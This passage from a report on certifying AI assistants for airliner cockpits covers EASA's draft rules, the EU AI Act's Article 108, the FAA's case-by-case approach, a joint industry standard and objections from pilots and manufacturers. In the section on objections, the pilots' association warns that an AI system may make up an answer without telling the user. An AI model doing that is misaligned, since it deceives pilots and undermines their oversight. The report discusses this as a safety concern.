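In a paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Asking this would have exposed the problem in Cranfield's automatic checklist, which required a pilot busy with a descent to take over halfway through.

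### How much can depend on a learned model

Engineers assign equipment a development assurance level based on the worst effect an error in it could have. The levels run from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). Higher levels require more rigorous development.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers train them offline on labelled examples. One reason is that testing alone cannot support the highest levels. The usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of hours flown without a failure, demonstrating that would take about three billion failure-free hours. For conventional software, engineers rely on a disciplined process that traces the code to its requirements,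 but they cannot trace a neural network's settings in the same way.

This limit could determine what a diversion assistant does. If a wrong recommendation could send an airliner to a runway that is too short, the learned model might fall under level A or B. The manufacturer could use a separate conventional program to block such runways, so that the learned model only ranks the remaining airports. A bad ranking would then waste time and money, and perhaps reduce the fuel margin. However, EASA does not lower a component's level just because it is part of a larger system, so the manufacturer would have to show that a bad ranking could not have worse effects.

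EASA does not allow models to learn in service either. It told Halldale that they should learn offline, and that manufacturers should introduce updates through controlled, documented changes. The Cognitive Shadow learned from each pilot's decisions, so it would need a frozen version to qualify.

### Where the European drafts stand

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, such as aircraft certification and operations. EASA had planned to publish it in 2026 and had not yet done so as of September. On its own, the first proposal gives little detail on how the new requirements would fit with CS 25.1302.

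EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Besides Level 3 systems, the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. On 5 December, EASA still listed the document as "Proposed Issue 3" on its consultation page.

Regulators may not approve more advanced assistants for many years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or Level 3A approvals before 2035, and Level 3B approvals only in 2050. These dates are forecasts, and a manufacturer with good evidence could apply sooner. Mitchell advises training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now.

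### How the EU AI Act reaches the cockpit

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets strict, binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that serve as safety components of regulated products. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) lists their main subjects as risk management, data, documentation and records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

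Most of these requirements do not apply directly to a cockpit manufacturer. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. The manufacturer must then follow those rules. The amended articles cover airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this part of the Act.

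The AI Act's list of product laws includes the basic aviation regulation only in connection with unmanned aircraft, so it is debatable whether an airliner's AI assistant formally counts as "high-risk". However, the airworthiness changes in Article 108 also apply to crewed aircraft, so the Commission must still consider the Act's high-risk requirements when it writes airworthiness rules for AI.

The Act's original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 108 and 2 August 2027 for the high-risk classification of AI in regulated products. In 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the second date to August 2028 at the latest. This delay would matter less for cockpit AI than for AI in other industries, because the practical obligations depend on when the EU finishes the aviation rules.

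The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text explains that fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion, and gives systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots as an example, so a fatigue monitor would fall outside the ban. An assistant that detects stress might need the safety exception, which could be hard to justify if an airline also used the readings to assess its pilots.

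### Does the Act rule out language models?

The AI Act does not ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although Barry Kirwan wrote in a 2025 paper for EUROCONTROL that it currently does. Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, bans uses such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, not types of model. The Act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", the category that includes large language models. Its introductory text expressly allows general-purpose systems to be high-risk systems themselves or components of them.

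Kirwan's statement more accurately describes what is practical today. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. The models in AeroCopilotBench often completed an emergency procedure on one attempt and failed it on the next, which would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. EASA's existing machine learning guidance also does not cover language models, so a manufacturer would have to agree on new kinds of evidence.

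Aviation Week reports that Airbus's partnership with Mistral AI is aimed partly at pilot assistance, which need not be safety-critical. Kirwan's 2026 paper with Stroeve and Everdij leaves generative AI out of its assessment method. EASA included language models in the research sessions at its September conference, which suggests that it is still working out how to assess them.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

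The FAA has so far preferred to learn from individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, is a strategy document and imposes no requirements of its own. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its seven principles:

- Work within the existing aviation system, and create new methods only where the old ones are clearly inadequate.
- Make sure AI is safe, and preferably use it to improve safety.
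- Avoid treating AI as a person, and keep its designers and developers accountable.
- Distinguish "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.
- Start with narrow, less critical functions.
- Gain experience where the risks are lower, such as on experimental aircraft or drones.
- Use standards that industry has agreed on.

In an early test, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power. The function is at level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins described the network, its training data, the conditions for its use and its test results. It then agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an "issue paper".

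The project shows that a learned adviser can go through the existing process, at least when the stakes are low. It is weaker evidence for a full co-pilot, because a poor cruising altitude wastes fuel and leaves the pilot hours to notice, while bad advice after an engine failure is more dangerous and leaves far less time. A pilot's presence also does not guarantee a useful check. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that medical AI often leaves a doctor responsible for the final decision, but that many safety-critical fields expect a system to meet its safety requirements without relying on human intervention.

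The FAA also issued guidance on AI and human factors in 2025, but it concerns the agency's own systems. For a cockpit assistant, the main US requirement on how pilots and equipment work together remains 14 CFR 25.1302.

### A joint standard that leaves out the pilot

Both regulators hope to rely on a common technical standard. The US-based standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. It would give developers an agreed process for preparing data, training and testing a model, and installing it in an aircraft without changing how the model behaves.

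Work on the standard has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave a publication target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

The first version covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to level C. SAE International and EUROCAE also exclude human factors from its scope. A developer could therefore follow every step and still have no evidence that pilots can predict what the assistant will do or reject its bad advice. A separate EUROCAE report on human factors is also still a draft and has the same target date.

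Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both EASA and the FAA had reservations about the standard. EASA worried that it would arrive too late for its rulemaking. The FAA objected that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model, and wanted more evidence about the finished product. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in input, then show that the installed system meets them.

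The FAA's objection is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a poor model. But measurements of the finished model are only as reliable as the test data, which is why the standard covers in such detail how developers choose that data.

### What binds and what is still a draft

| Text | Latest known status | Effect on a manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302 (EU) | In force | Binding as part of an aircraft's certification basis |
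| 14 CFR 25.1302 (US) | In force | Binding regulation |
| AI Act, Article 108 (EU) | In force | Indirect, through future aviation rules |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 (EU) | Published March 2024 | Guidance that EASA can apply in a project |
| Concept Paper Issue 3 (EU) | Draft, December 2026 | None yet |
| NPA 2025-07 (EU) | Draft, September 2026 | None yet |
| EASA's second AI proposal (EU) | Unpublished, September 2026 | None yet |
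| FAA roadmap (US) | Published 2024 | Strategy, not binding |
| Collins issue paper (US) | Agreed with the FAA | Covers that function only |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (joint) | Draft, October 2026 | None yet, and voluntary once published |

EASA's approach lets a manufacturer see early what kind of evidence it will need, but the manufacturer has to design around drafts that may change. The FAA's approach has produced a workable agreement sooner, but only for one simple function, and the next applicant may have to negotiate much of the evidence again.

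EASA writes about "human-AI teaming" and an AI that can hold some authority, while the FAA warns against personifying AI. In practice, both require a human organisation to take responsibility. The FAA's language makes this responsibility clearer, but EASA's is more useful for designing an assistant that shares tasks and disagrees with the pilot.

### Objections from industry and pilots

Manufacturers fear having to prove the same system safe twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, argue that duplicate approvals could make some AI systems too expensive to develop, including ones that would improve safety. They want the US and EU regulators to accept each other's findings under the existing aviation safety agreement and to run joint trial projects. Their employers would benefit from a single approval, but the concern is plausible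 because airlines on each side of the Atlantic routinely fly airliners built on the other.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned in comments to Halldale against rules that seem to give AI any authority of its own in safety-critical settings. Level 2B does this, so better explanations or more testing would not settle the disagreement. The association also warns that an AI system may stop answering at the edge of its operational domain, or make up an answer without telling the user. EASA's domain-monitoring requirements address this concern, although a monitor can also miss an unfamiliar situation.

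The association also wants pilots to control the data they generate, and calls for collective consent, protection against punishment and commercial exploitation, and a share of any commercial benefit. EASA's proposal, meanwhile, depends on representative training data and continuous monitoring once the system is in service. An airline that wants to record which recommendations its crews reject would probably need an agreement with its pilots first, because crews who expect the records to be used against them may accept advice they would otherwise question.
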